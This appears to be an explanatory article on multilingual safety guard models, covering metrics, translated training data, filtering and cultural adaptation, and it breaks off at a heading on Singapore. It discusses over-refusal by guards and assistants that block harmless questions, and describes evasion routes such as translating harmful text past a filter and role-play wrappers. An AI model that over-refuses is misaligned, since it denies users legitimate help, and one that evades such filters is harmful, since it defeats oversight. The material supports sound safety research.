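# Multilingual guard models: safety classifiers that filter prompts and responses across languages

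## What a guard model does, and what changes outside English

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels a user's message or an AI assistant's answer as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It is separate from the assistant model, the language model that answers the user, and is usually smaller. Assistants go through their own safety training, but people still find wordings that get harmful answers out of them, so developers add a guard as another layer of protection. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, points out that keeping the two models separate also lets an operator update, calibrate and monitor the guard without changing the assistant.

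Developers built most of the early guards for English, and their accuracy tends to drop in other languages. A system's language gap is the difference between its safety performance in English and in another language. Assistants have language gaps too, so a guard may be weakest in the languages where the assistant is least safe.

### One request through a guarded assistant

The announcement of the guard for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, uses the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb. The message goes first to the prompt guard, which checks user requests. The guard outputs the label "unsafe" and the category "violent".

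Other software turns the guard's label into an action. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the usual ones: allow the request, block it, log it, reroute it, or escalate it for review. Blocking is not always the best choice. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish guard whose operators answer messages about self-harm with support resources, because a bare refusal does little for someone in distress.

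If the request goes through, the response guard checks the assistant's answer. In Qwen's example, the assistant declines to help, and the guard labels the answer safe, assigns no harm category, and marks it as a refusal. If the assistant had supplied instructions instead, only the response guard could still have stopped them. Qwen's streaming guard, by contrast, receives the prompt at the same time as the assistant and scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the assistant writes it.

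Operators differ on how strictly to filter prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) contrasts a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets borderline prompts through and relies on the assistant to answer them properly, with a "prevent-at-source" approach, which blocks them even if the answer might have been harmless. The team suspects that this difference is why safety labels vary more across public test sets for prompts than for responses.

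### Harm categories and the three labels

The written policy is usually a harm taxonomy, a list of the harm categories the guard uses to label text. A common starting point is the list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card describes a guard aligned to that list. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, the model receives the conversation along with 14 coded categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of code interpreters), and generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes that apply. The definitions can be quite specific. S11, in Meta's wording, covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm, including disordered eating, and S13 covers factual errors about elections, such as the wrong time or place to vote.

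Other guard models use different categories. Qwen3Guard has nine, including copyright violation, politically sensitive topics and, for prompts only, jailbreaks (attempts to override the assistant's instructions). Bielik Guard has five. Wróbel and colleagues left out disinformation, jailbreaks and copyright because judging them often requires context outside the text or facts that change over time. Two guards can therefore classify the same message differently even when each applies its own policy correctly.

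Within such a policy there are up to three separate labelling tasks: deciding whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to do all three. The response needs a separate refusal label because a refusal is appropriate after a harmful prompt but not after a harmless one. Refusing or blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a guard that labels only harm cannot detect it in an assistant, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful.

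### Counting the errors

Suppose someone tests a prompt guard on 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts, with these (invented) results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful prompts | 80 | 20 |
| 100 safe prompts | 10 | 90 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that get through, here 20%. Recall is one minus that, 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that the guard flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 out of 90, or about 89%. Most papers then report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

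F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That comes to 0.84 here, which many papers would print as 84.

Many guards score a prompt and label it unsafe if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. If the guard now flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the safe ones, F1 is still 0.84, even though the miss rate has halved and the false positive rate has more than doubled.

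Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, and real traffic is mostly harmless. If the guard from the table screened 10,000 prompts of which only 100 were harmful, it would flag 80 of those and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. Wróbel and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran guards on prompts from Polish users. HerBERT-PL-Guard, an earlier Polish classifier, had a false positive rate of only 4.70%, but just 31.55% of its flags were correct. Their own model of the same size had a false positive rate of 0.63%, and 77.65% of its flags were correct. They were grading a competitor to their own guard, but scarce harmful prompts would lower precision whoever ran the test.

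Their first release overreacted to crime-related text, so they adjusted the threshold for that category and changed nothing else. In the smaller model, this raised precision on user prompts from 67.27% to 77.65%, but it lowered recall on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, from 70.2% to 55.7%.

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The right mode depends on whose policy the operator wants to enforce. On Aegis, an English test set with a strict policy, the largest version scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which has a more permissive policy, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's reported averages use the better mode for each test set, but an operator would have to choose a mode for live traffic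 without knowing the correct labels.

### From one language to a hundred

Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) set the pattern for open guards. Meta trained Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to classify English prompts and responses against a risk taxonomy. Llama Guard 3 followed in 2024 and covered eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Two other well-known guards from that year, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, covered only or mainly English, according to *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), a study of guards for Polish.

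Guard models with wider language coverage arrived in 2025. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and was trained on a mix of translated English examples and real conversations. In the same month, *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) claimed coverage of 132 languages for a system that translates the input into English before classifying it. The claimed figure for Qwen3Guard was 119. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) then claimed 100 for a much smaller classifier. HaloGuard 1.0 followed in July 2026 with 46.

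Established model lines expanded their language coverage less. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* adds image support and keeps the language list of Llama Guard 3, according to its model card. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, dates its release to 30 April 2025. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* model card lists nine languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Mandarin. ShieldGemma's text models, at up to 27 billion parameters, are far larger than any guard in the table below, which omits them because they focus on English.

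| Guard | Date | Parameters (billions) | Languages claimed | Checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1, 8 | 8 | Prompts and responses | Meta |
| PolyGuard | April 2025 | 0.5, 7, 8 | 17 | Prompts, responses, refusals | Kumar and colleagues |
| X-Guard | April 2025 | 3.7, translator included | 132 | Prompts and responses | Upadhayay and Behzadan |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 | The same 8 | Prompts and responses, with images | Meta |
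| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | August 2025 | 8 | 9 | Prompts and responses | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3Guard | October 2025 | 0.6, 4, 8 | 119 | Prompts, responses, refusals | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| CREST | December 2025 | 0.28, 0.56 | 100 | Prompts and responses | Bansal and Mishra |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | July 2026 | 0.8, 4 | 46 | Prompts only | *HaloGuard 1.0* |

### What a language count is worth

The fourth column lists the languages each maker claims to cover, but the makers count them differently. Qwen's 119 "languages and dialects" include eight varieties of Arabic and count Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. Chinese and English together make up almost half of the guard's training data, and the Qwen Team translated that data into only 15 additional languages. For the others, the claim depends on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned. CREST's 100 languages are likewise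 those of its underlying general text model, and Bansal and Mishra trained the guard itself on 13.

A long list of supported languages also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 responses into 132 languages and ran X-Guard on them. Its accuracy was 97.20% in English and 70.38% across the 132 languages. On their French test, Llama Guard 3, which supports eight languages, scored 87.2% to X-Guard's 70.4%, though X-Guard did much better in Hindi.

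A guard can also work in a language that its maker doesn't list as supported. Llama Guard 3's list doesn't include Polish, but Krasnodębska and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.84 for the model on their Polish test set (averaged over the safe and unsafe classes). PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter version, which does list Polish, scored 0.92. The comparison may favor Llama Guard 3 somewhat, because human annotators made the test labels by correcting the original Llama Guard's output.

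Makers often describe language coverage in terms of resources. A high-resource language has plenty of text and labelled data to train on, and a low-resource language has little, but there is no agreed boundary between the two. Krasnodębska and colleagues call Polish medium-resource. Bansal and Mishra put Thai among their low-resource test languages, although Meta had supported it since 2024, and put Swahili and Filipino among the high-resource ones. A claim that a guard works "in low-resource languages" should therefore list the languages.

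### Two ways to fail in another language

A guard that loses accuracy outside English can miss harm, or it can flag harmless text.

Outside English, a guard model can miss nearly all toxic text. Kumar and colleagues measured recall on several collections of toxic text. DuoGuard, a small multilingual guard from 2025, caught 93.65% of the toxic texts in an English set and 0.72% in a Ukrainian one. The sets are not translations of each other, so some of that difference could come from the material. But another guard in the same comparison, Aegis-Defensive, caught 62.80% of the Ukrainian texts, which suggests that their toxicity is detectable, though recall alone can't show whether Aegis-Defensive recognised the harm or simply flagged a lot of Ukrainian text. An attacker can exploit a gap like DuoGuard's by translating text to get it past the filter.

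False positives draw less attention, partly because many safety test sets contain mostly or only harmful items. They affect ordinary users, whose harmless questions are blocked more often because of the language they write in. Wróbel and colleagues report that multilingual guards such as Llama Guard 3 have higher false positive rates and lower precision on Polish text than their own Polish-only models. They have an interest in promoting those models, and Polish is far from the hardest case. For most of the languages in the table's longer lists, nobody has published a false positive rate on real user traffic.

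Making a guard less strict reduces over-blocking but lets more harmful prompts through, and the size of this tradeoff varies by language, so using a single setting for all languages is risky. The Qwen Team tested the strict and loose modes of its guard on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts. When the largest version went from strict to loose mode, F1 fell from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.9 to 77.4 in Spanish. In Arabic it fell from 88.4 to 43.5, and across a group of thirty less widely tested languages it fell from 83.9 to 43.9. Loose mode can only remove flags, so the drop must come from harmful prompts that the guard no longer catches. An operator who tested only in English and switched to loose mode to reduce over-blocking would see a moderate loss in English but miss the much larger loss in Arabic.

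## Making training data by translating English examples

A guard learns what to flag from labelled examples, and most of those available to developers are in English. Paying native speakers to write and label harmful text in dozens of languages is slow and expensive, so most makers of multilingual guards use machine translation instead. They translate labelled English examples, copy each label onto its translations, remove bad translations, decide how much of each language to keep, and train the guard on the result. Copying the labels, or label propagation, makes this approach cheaper because someone has to judge each example only once, and each additional language needs only translation.

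### Choosing and labelling the English examples

PolyGuardMix, the training set Kumar and colleagues built for PolyGuard, has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million come from translating WildGuardMix, an English collection of single exchanges between users and assistants, and the rest are real conversations. If each English example appears once in every language, the translated samples come from about 90,000 originals. Any kind of harm missing from WildGuardMix is also missing from the translated data in all 17 languages.

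WildGuardMix already marked its texts as harmful or harmless, but Kumar and colleagues also wanted harm categories. They had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o label the English text separately, then settled conflicts using the existing labels and a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model tended to find more violations, so the final labels lean towards flagging text, and PolyGuard learned this bias in every language.

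The Qwen Team also labelled its data by machine, with several Qwen models voting. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the safety labels scored an F1 above 0.9 against a set labelled by humans. Some errors remain, and label propagation copies each one into every target language.

Astroware generated its English examples from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. *HaloGuard 1.0* is the company's report on its own product, so the figures here and below are its claims. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, one harmful subcategory covers choosing accelerants for arson, and its harmless counterparts include how forensic scientists detect accelerants. Without such pairs, a guard could score well in training by treating "accelerant" as a sign of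 harm, and would then block a fire investigator's legitimate questions.

The Qwen Team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, but less strictly. Its example pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which stops the guard from treating "how to make" as suspicious. This doesn't help the guard recognize a harmless question about bombs, but Astroware's stricter pairing should.

Harmless versions of harmful prompts are hard to write. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated matched harmful and harmless prompts in dozens of languages for training assistants, then had a sample checked by safety experts who between them spoke 11 of the languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. Some of the "safe" examples in data like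 this will teach a guard model to let harmful requests through.

### Translating text that translators refuse

Kumar and colleagues used two open translation models. TowerInstruct, which has 7 billion parameters, translated the examples into the nine languages it supports besides English. NLLB, which has 3.3 billion parameters and covers many more languages, translated them into the other seven: Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Swedish and Thai.

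The choice between NLLB and TowerInstruct was based on a test in which each model translated the 1,725 items in WildGuardMix's test portion and GPT-4o graded the output. For Chinese prompts, GPT-4o rated 401 of NLLB's translations and 162 of TowerInstruct's as bad. For Hindi, which TowerInstruct doesn't support, it rated 69 of NLLB's and 1,691 of TowerInstruct's as bad.

The assistants' responses were harder to translate than the prompts. TowerInstruct produced fewer bad translations of responses than NLLB in eight of its nine languages, but in eight of the nine it also produced fewer that GPT-4o rated entirely correct. In every language, fewer than half of TowerInstruct's response translations were entirely correct. Part of the problem may be that the pipeline splits long texts into chunks and translates each one separately, so the translator can't use earlier parts of a response as context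 for later ones.

General-purpose language models can also translate, but their safety training may make them refuse to translate harmful prompts. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, used Google Translate partly because it doesn't refuse. Astroware assigned each group of languages to one of several language models, and sent the African languages to a model that had proved willing to handle sensitive content. It still typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful records in each language to refusals, and more in low-resource languages. The lost records are almost all harmful examples, because models seldom refuse to translate harmless text.

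Neuwinger and colleagues avoided the refusals by replacing the words that make a prompt harmful with a placeholder such as "illicit substance", translating the now harmless sentence, and then replacing the placeholder directly in the target language. They built their data for assistants, but a guard developer could use the same method.

Translation also changes the tone of a text, because language models tend to turn a terse, slangy request into a polite, complete sentence. If the training data contains slang only in English and tidy prose in every other language, the guard may misjudge how people really write in those languages, or use style as a clue to the label. Astroware therefore has the translator state the source's register and tone before writing a translation that keeps them.

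Astroware did not translate all of its English data. The English set includes attack wrappers, such as role-play or a false claim of authority, around both harmful and harmless requests. The company translated the plain requests and their twins but not the wrapped versions, because the wrappers rely on English phrasing and have less reliable labels. Instead, it applied mechanical disguises, such as encodings, to the translated text. So when a user wraps a harmful request in a Tamil role-play, the guard has been trained on that kind of attack mostly in English.

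### Does the label survive translation?

Label propagation assumes that a translated request is exactly as harmful as the original. Kumar and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 items for each of the 16 languages other than English. Three bilingual annotators per language rated each translation from 0 to 100 and labelled both the English and the translated text as harmful or safe. The mean translation score was 81.15, ranging from 76.39 for Japanese to 84.72 for Hindi.

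To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the labels always match and 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance. Kumar and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 among the annotators and 0.94 between the majority label of the English text and that of its translation.

An agreement score of 0.46 is low. If half of the items are harmful, two annotators chosen at random disagreed on about 27% of all items. The paper's scores for individual languages are slightly worse, averaging about 0.41, and none is above 0.48. Translation isn't the cause, because the annotators disagreed just as much about the English text. People differ on what counts as harmful, and a guard trained on a single label per item learns only one side of many arguable cases.

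The 0.94 looks much better. With 50 items split evenly between harmful and safe, one changed label gives an alpha of about 0.96, the score for seven of the languages. French, Spanish and Swedish had no changed labels. Japanese scored 0.76, which corresponds to roughly six changed labels.

However, the same three people labelled both versions of each item. Someone who has judged the English text harmful will probably judge its translation harmful too, even if the translation alone would have seemed milder. The 0.94 therefore shows that people who see both versions rarely label them differently, but not that someone given only the translation, as the guard is, would choose the same label. Neither alpha compares the annotators' labels with the machine-made labels in PolyGuardMix.

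The sample is also limited because half of it came from PolyGuard's test set, which GPT-4o translated more carefully, by drafting, criticising and revising. Only about 25 items per language represent the translations the guard trained on.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) suggests that it matters whether a judge model compares translations with their sources side by side or labels each independently. In the side-by-side check of a set of translated test items, the judge found that 99.6% preserved the intent or, for mathematics problems, the content. When a judge labelled the English prompts and the translations independently, the labels matched for only 92.6%, and 6.7% of the prompts judged harmful in English were judged benign after translation. Some of the changed labels are the second judge's errors, since it agreed with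 the original dataset's labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. The true rate of label change is probably between the two results.

If a translation softens a harmful request but keeps the "unsafe" label from the English example, the guard learns to flag a mild sentence in that language. This kind of error probably causes more false positives than misses.

The reverse error, in which a translator makes harmless text toxic, seems to be rare. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation models for 1,600 languages, reports tests of two new systems and two older ones, including a version of NLLB, on 207 languages. A toxicity classifier flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations for added toxicity in every configuration. The researchers warn that their test text may have been too mild to cause the error. Text for training guards is much harsher.

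Developers can also relabel the translations. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes using an annotator model to write risk labels and reasons for the translated conversations. The team kept the original labels and dropped examples whose new labels didn't match them. This catches some translations whose meaning has changed, but it depends on how well the annotator model reads the language, and the model reads worst in the languages where translation is also worst.

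### Filtering out bad translations

Astroware runs three filters on its translations, each aimed at a failure it had seen.

The refusal filter replaced a check that searched for English refusal phrases. That check had missed a translator's refusal in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless prompt. The new filter uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even across languages. The filter compares each translation with 16 standard refusal phrases and drops it if its similarity to any of them exceeds 0.72. In Astroware's tests, this threshold fell between the scores for real translations (0.40 to 0.61) and those for refusals (0.85 to 0.95).

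The repetition filter targets translations in which the model got stuck in a loop, which happened in more than 27% of one model's Yoruba output. It requires no knowledge of the language and drops a translation if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct, or if any pair of neighbouring words occurs four or more times. Outputs under eight words are exempt.

The filter for lost intent does need that knowledge. A second language model compares each harmful prompt with its translation and rejects the translation if it softens, hedges or only summarizes the request. Astroware doesn't check harmless prompts this way because they remain harmless when softened.

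In a small pilot with Amharic, the intent checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that the refusal filter and a manual review had confirmed as accurate, apparently because it worked too poorly in Amharic to judge them. Astroware switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on the other two filters. That was reasonable given the pilot result, but the remaining filters only detect refusals and loops, so a fluent mistranslation in one of these languages enters the training data with its English label attached. Translators also make more mistakes in these languages.

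Joshi and colleagues translated each text into the target language, such as Thai, then back into English, and ran an English guard on both the original and the back-translation. They kept the example only if the guard gave both the same label, so they didn't need a checker that reads the target language. This comparison tests for the translation error that matters most for a guard, a change in the safety label, and ignores small shifts in meaning.

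Checking translations by translating them back into English has drawbacks, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. If the back-translation contains a mistake, an example whose Thai was fine gets discarded. The check also can't detect stilted translations, because a word-for-word rendering that no Thai speaker would write may translate back perfectly. The researchers added a judge model that scored fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting, but set the pass mark at 3.5 out of 5 so that it removed very little.

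### Whether filtering improves the guard

The evidence is mixed on whether cleaner translations produce a better guard. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate GPT-4o's grades, used it to remove poorly translated samples from PolyGuardMix, and retrained two versions of PolyGuard. The version built on Mistral's Ministral model improved, but the one built on Qwen2.5 got worse on most test sets.

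Their explanation is that toxic text on the internet is itself messy, so a guard trained on clumsy translations is better prepared for it. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the Ministral version improved. There are simpler possible explanations. The quality classifier was right only 82% of the time and missed about a quarter of the bad translations, and each result comes from a single evaluation run. The filter also removed inaccurate translations even when the label was still correct, so it could discard useful training examples, such as a clumsily translated request for help making a bomb.

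Joshi and colleagues, whose main filter checks the label itself, had somewhat better results. Filtering raised their guard's average F1 across eight sets of prompts and responses from 83.12 to 84.17. Most of the gain came from a few sets, such as XSafety, which has prompts in ten languages and where F1 rose from 62.77 to 66.97. On PolyGuard's test set, F1 fell slightly for both prompts and responses. Joshi and colleagues applied the label check and the translation judge together, so readers can't tell from their figures which of the two helped.

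Filters that remove a translator's refusals and repetitive loops need less justification, because these outputs are useless as training examples. The evidence for subtler filters is weak, with an average gain of one point and mixed results. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on balancing the data, where mistakes have caused visible problems.

### The script shortcut

In its first attempt at a multilingual guard, Astroware translated only the harmful English prompts, reasoning that the guard lacked these in other languages. The guard then flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe, with near-total confidence.

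The guard had learned what the data showed. Every Chinese example in training was harmful, so the Chinese script alone was enough to predict the label. In terms of odds:

odds of harm, given the script = odds of harm overall × (share of harmful examples in that script / share of safe examples in that script)

If no safe training example uses the script, the odds that a training example in that script is unsafe are infinite, and the guard can classify it from the script alone. This is the same as the "accelerant" problem, but with an entire writing system instead of a single word.

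Here too, the remedy is to include each language in both the harmful and the safe examples. If Chinese makes up the same share of each, the fraction equals one and a classifier can't infer the label from the script. Astroware now translates every harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart. Kumar and colleagues translated WildGuardMix's harmless examples as well as its harmful ones, so PolyGuard's data never had this gap.

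Adding safe text in 46 languages then caused the guard to miss more harmful prompts in English. Astroware had first merged all the data without limits, and translated safe prompts made up 65.6% of it. In the Qwen Team's experiments, doubling the proportion of safe examples likewise made its guard more permissive, and borderline items moved from unsafe to safe.

Astroware responded by protecting the English data. It limits every other language to eight records per subcategory, and its pipeline keeps all the basic English records when it trims the dataset to size. The released data is 37.3% English, 44.7% translated safe prompts and 18.0% translated harmful prompts.

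Astroware describes the balance between harmful and safe prompts in each language as approximately one to one, apart from harmful records lost to refusals. Its own breakdown of the released data shows something different:

| Language group | Harmful share of the group's data | Share of all data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 37.3% |
| Low-resource African | 36.1% | 8.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 8.4% |
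| Indic | 28.7% | 10.5% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 4.3% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 5.2% |

The English data is split almost evenly between safe and harmful prompts, but the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data has about three safe prompts for every harmful one. Refusals can't account for this difference, because losing 20% of the harmful half of a balanced set would still leave it about 44% harmful. Much of the difference comes from harmless prompts on everyday topics, which make up 21.0% of the data in these three languages and 7.9% in English.

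Astroware says that its fix is "only partial" and that the guard still flags too much harmless text outside English, most of all in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. If the guard were still using script as a shortcut in the simple way described above, this imbalance should push it towards calling non-English text safe instead. The company blames thin coverage of harmful text in those two groups, but in the table both have a larger harmful share than Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard does much better. So the ratio of harmful to safe examples doesn't fully explain the errors. Translation quality could also matter, as could the underlying model's ability in each language before training, but the report includes no test of either.

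### What translated data gains

Translation makes it easy to mix training and test data by mistake. If the German version of a prompt is in the training set and the Korean version is in the test set, the guard is in effect being tested on a prompt it was trained on. Astroware therefore puts each prompt, its twin, and all their variants and translations in the same set.

PolyGuard's main result comes from its own test set, which Kumar and colleagues made by translating the test portion of WildGuardMix. On prompts, the version built on Qwen2.5 scored an F1 of 87.1, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, scored 83.8.

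The comparison favours PolyGuard because its training and test examples come from the same English collection and were labelled by the same procedure, and because the test covers nine languages that Llama Guard 3 doesn't claim to support. On multilingual test sets from other researchers, PolyGuard still led, but by less, with an average F1 of 74.9 to Llama Guard 3's 61.0. Aegis-Defensive, an older guard without dedicated multilingual training, scored 70.5 on the same sets.

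Neither comparison isolates the effect of translation, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and English data. Joshi and colleagues came closer by comparing NVIDIA's earlier English guard with a new one that has the same underlying model but was also trained on translations into eight other languages. On the same eight sets of prompts and responses, average F1 across nine languages was 64.2 for the earlier guard and 81.7 for the new one. Their other changes, including filtering, extra jailbreak examples and adapting the text to local cultures, together added another 2.5 points.

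## Training data from native speakers, real conversations and local culture

Some harms have no English counterpart, so translated English examples can't cover them. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim. ShieldGemma let it through, and the assistant praised the country's religious unity, ignoring millions of Christians and Hindus.

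Policies differ between countries too. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for Singapore whose labelling instructions list eight protected traits, such as race, religion and age. Sexuality isn't on the list, so a slur against gay people counts as an insult rather than hateful content. A label copied from an English dataset with a different policy could be wrong in Singapore even if the translation were perfect.

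If a guard is trained only on translations, its training data may also lack the spellings people use. Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, borrows words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien (a Chinese language) and spells them in Latin letters. Tan and colleagues' examples include "makan" (food, from Malay) and "chio bu" (an attractive woman, from Hokkien). A machine translator working from English produces standard Malay or Chinese characters instead. Many people also type Hindi in Latin letters, but a translator normally outputs it in its own script.

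Developers have tried to fill these gaps with real conversations, English examples rewritten for another culture, and local text, either collected or generated. Only some of this is native data, meaning examples written by speakers of the language.

### Real conversations

The real conversations in PolyGuard's training set, about 430,000 samples, come from LMSys-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with AI assistants. Kumar and colleagues used only GPT-4o to label them because Llama Guard 3 did poorly on non-English text.

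The most common harm categories in these real conversations are sex crimes and sexual content, whereas in WildGuardMix, the English source of the translated data, they are non-violent crimes and hate. This may be partly because 87% of WildGuardMix's training portion is synthetic, according to Tan and colleagues, so its mix of harms mostly reflects what its makers chose to generate.

To see what the real conversations contributed, Kumar and colleagues trained each version of PolyGuard on translated data only, on real conversations only, and on both:

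| PolyGuard version | Training data | PolyGuard's own test (F1) | Other multilingual tests (F1) | Collections of toxic text (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| | Real | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral, 8B | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| | Real | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
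| Smallest, 0.5B | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
| | Real | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
| | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that mixing real conversations with translated data makes the guard more robust, but most of the gains are tiny. On the other multilingual tests, the mix raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.36 points. Each evaluation was run only once, so these gains could easily be noise. Recall on toxic text rose by 0.2 points for Ministral, 1.5 for Qwen2.5 and 4.0 for the smallest version, though recall doesn't count false positives. On PolyGuard's own test, which consists of translations, F1 fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The mixed set is also 29% larger than the translated one, so its size alone could explain some of the improvement.

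In the two larger versions, training on real conversations alone matched or beat training on the translated data on the outside tests, with less than a third as many examples, but did very poorly on PolyGuard's own test. Kumar and colleagues point out that the outside tests are closer to the real conversations, so each guard did best on text that resembled its training data. An operator whose traffic is ordinary chat should probably care more about the outside tests.

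### Adapting English examples to another culture

Joshi and colleagues tried to make translated data less American without hiring native writers. Their pipeline, CultureGuard, first uses a language model to sort the English examples into generic ones, such as a question about how to rob a house, and ones tied to a particular culture. The model's decisions matched GPT-4o's 95.32% of the time.

Another model, Mixtral-8x22B, adapts the culturally specific examples to the target culture, replacing names, festivals, food and places but keeping the intent. For India, it changes a request for another joke about Jews to one about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Joshi and colleagues chose Mixtral partly because it doesn't refuse to rewrite harmful text. They do all of this in English because they found that open models write other languages less well.

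Four models then label the rewritten text, and the example is kept only if the majority label matches the original. Google Translate produces the final version, and the filters described in the previous section check whether the label is still correct after translation.

GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or made only superficial changes. The method also can't add harms missing from the English data, since it replaces one group or festival with another and keeps the same list of harm categories.

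Adaptation raised average F1 from 81.69, for plain translation, to 82.78. If the guard had learned about local cultures, it should have improved most on CultureGuard's own test set, which was adapted the same way. There, F1 rose by only 0.7 points on prompts and 0.1 on responses. The largest gain, 4.0 points, was on the prompts in PolyGuard's test set, which are plain translations. The extra check by four models, which plain translation lacked, may have helped by removing doubtful labels.

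*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extended the CultureGuard data to ten Indic languages: Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. The two papers share an author. The extended dataset has about 33,000 entries per language, divided into generic harms, jailbreaks and a cultural category. Google Translate produced the generic and jailbreak examples from English and the cultural examples from Hindi.

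A cultural example in Tamil has therefore been rewritten for India by Mixtral, then translated into Hindi and from Hindi into Tamil, without a Tamil speaker writing any of it. India is also too large to treat as one culture. Most Sikhs speak Punjabi, so a joke about Sardars may not mean the same thing in Punjabi as in Hindi. Some labels are also debatable. One published example, a Marathi request for help with an essay in favour of British rule in India, is labelled unsafe as identity hate, and a guard that learns this rule will block some students' history assignments.

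Bramhecha and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, IndicGuard, on the data and compared it with NVIDIA's CultureGuard on their own test set. Across the ten languages and English, IndicGuard scored an F1 (averaged over the safe and unsafe classes) of 85.1 against CultureGuard's 81.8 on cultural prompts, 86.8 against 81.8 on generic prompts, and 92.2 against 88.0 on jailbreak prompts.

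The IndicGuard paper credits the model's lead to its Indic training data, but this is hard to believe because the lead was almost as large in English, where Indic data should matter least. On generic and cultural prompts together, IndicGuard led by 4.8 points across all languages and by 4.5 points in English. The different underlying model, or training on data from the same source as the test, could account for most of the lead. The headline comparison on responses also seems to contain a copying error. In every language, CultureGuard's score on the full test matches its score without the jailbreak examples to four decimal places. It did much better on jailbreaks than on the rest, so including them should have changed the score.

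In the paper's detailed results, adding cultural examples to the generic data barely changed overall F1, which went from 82.0 to 82.1 on prompts and from 78.5 to 78.4 on responses. F1 fell slightly in each of the 11 languages. The paper's conclusion nevertheless credits the cultural examples with a measurable improvement. The paper names the test set only for the version trained on generic data alone, so a harder test for the other version might explain the drop, but the results show no sign of a gain.

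IndicGuard's reported false positive rate of 0.00% on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts for detecting over-refusal, isn't useful evidence. The reported percentages are consistent with each other only if one prompt was counted as safe and the other 449 as harmful, and one safe prompt is too few to establish a false positive rate.

### Local text for Singapore

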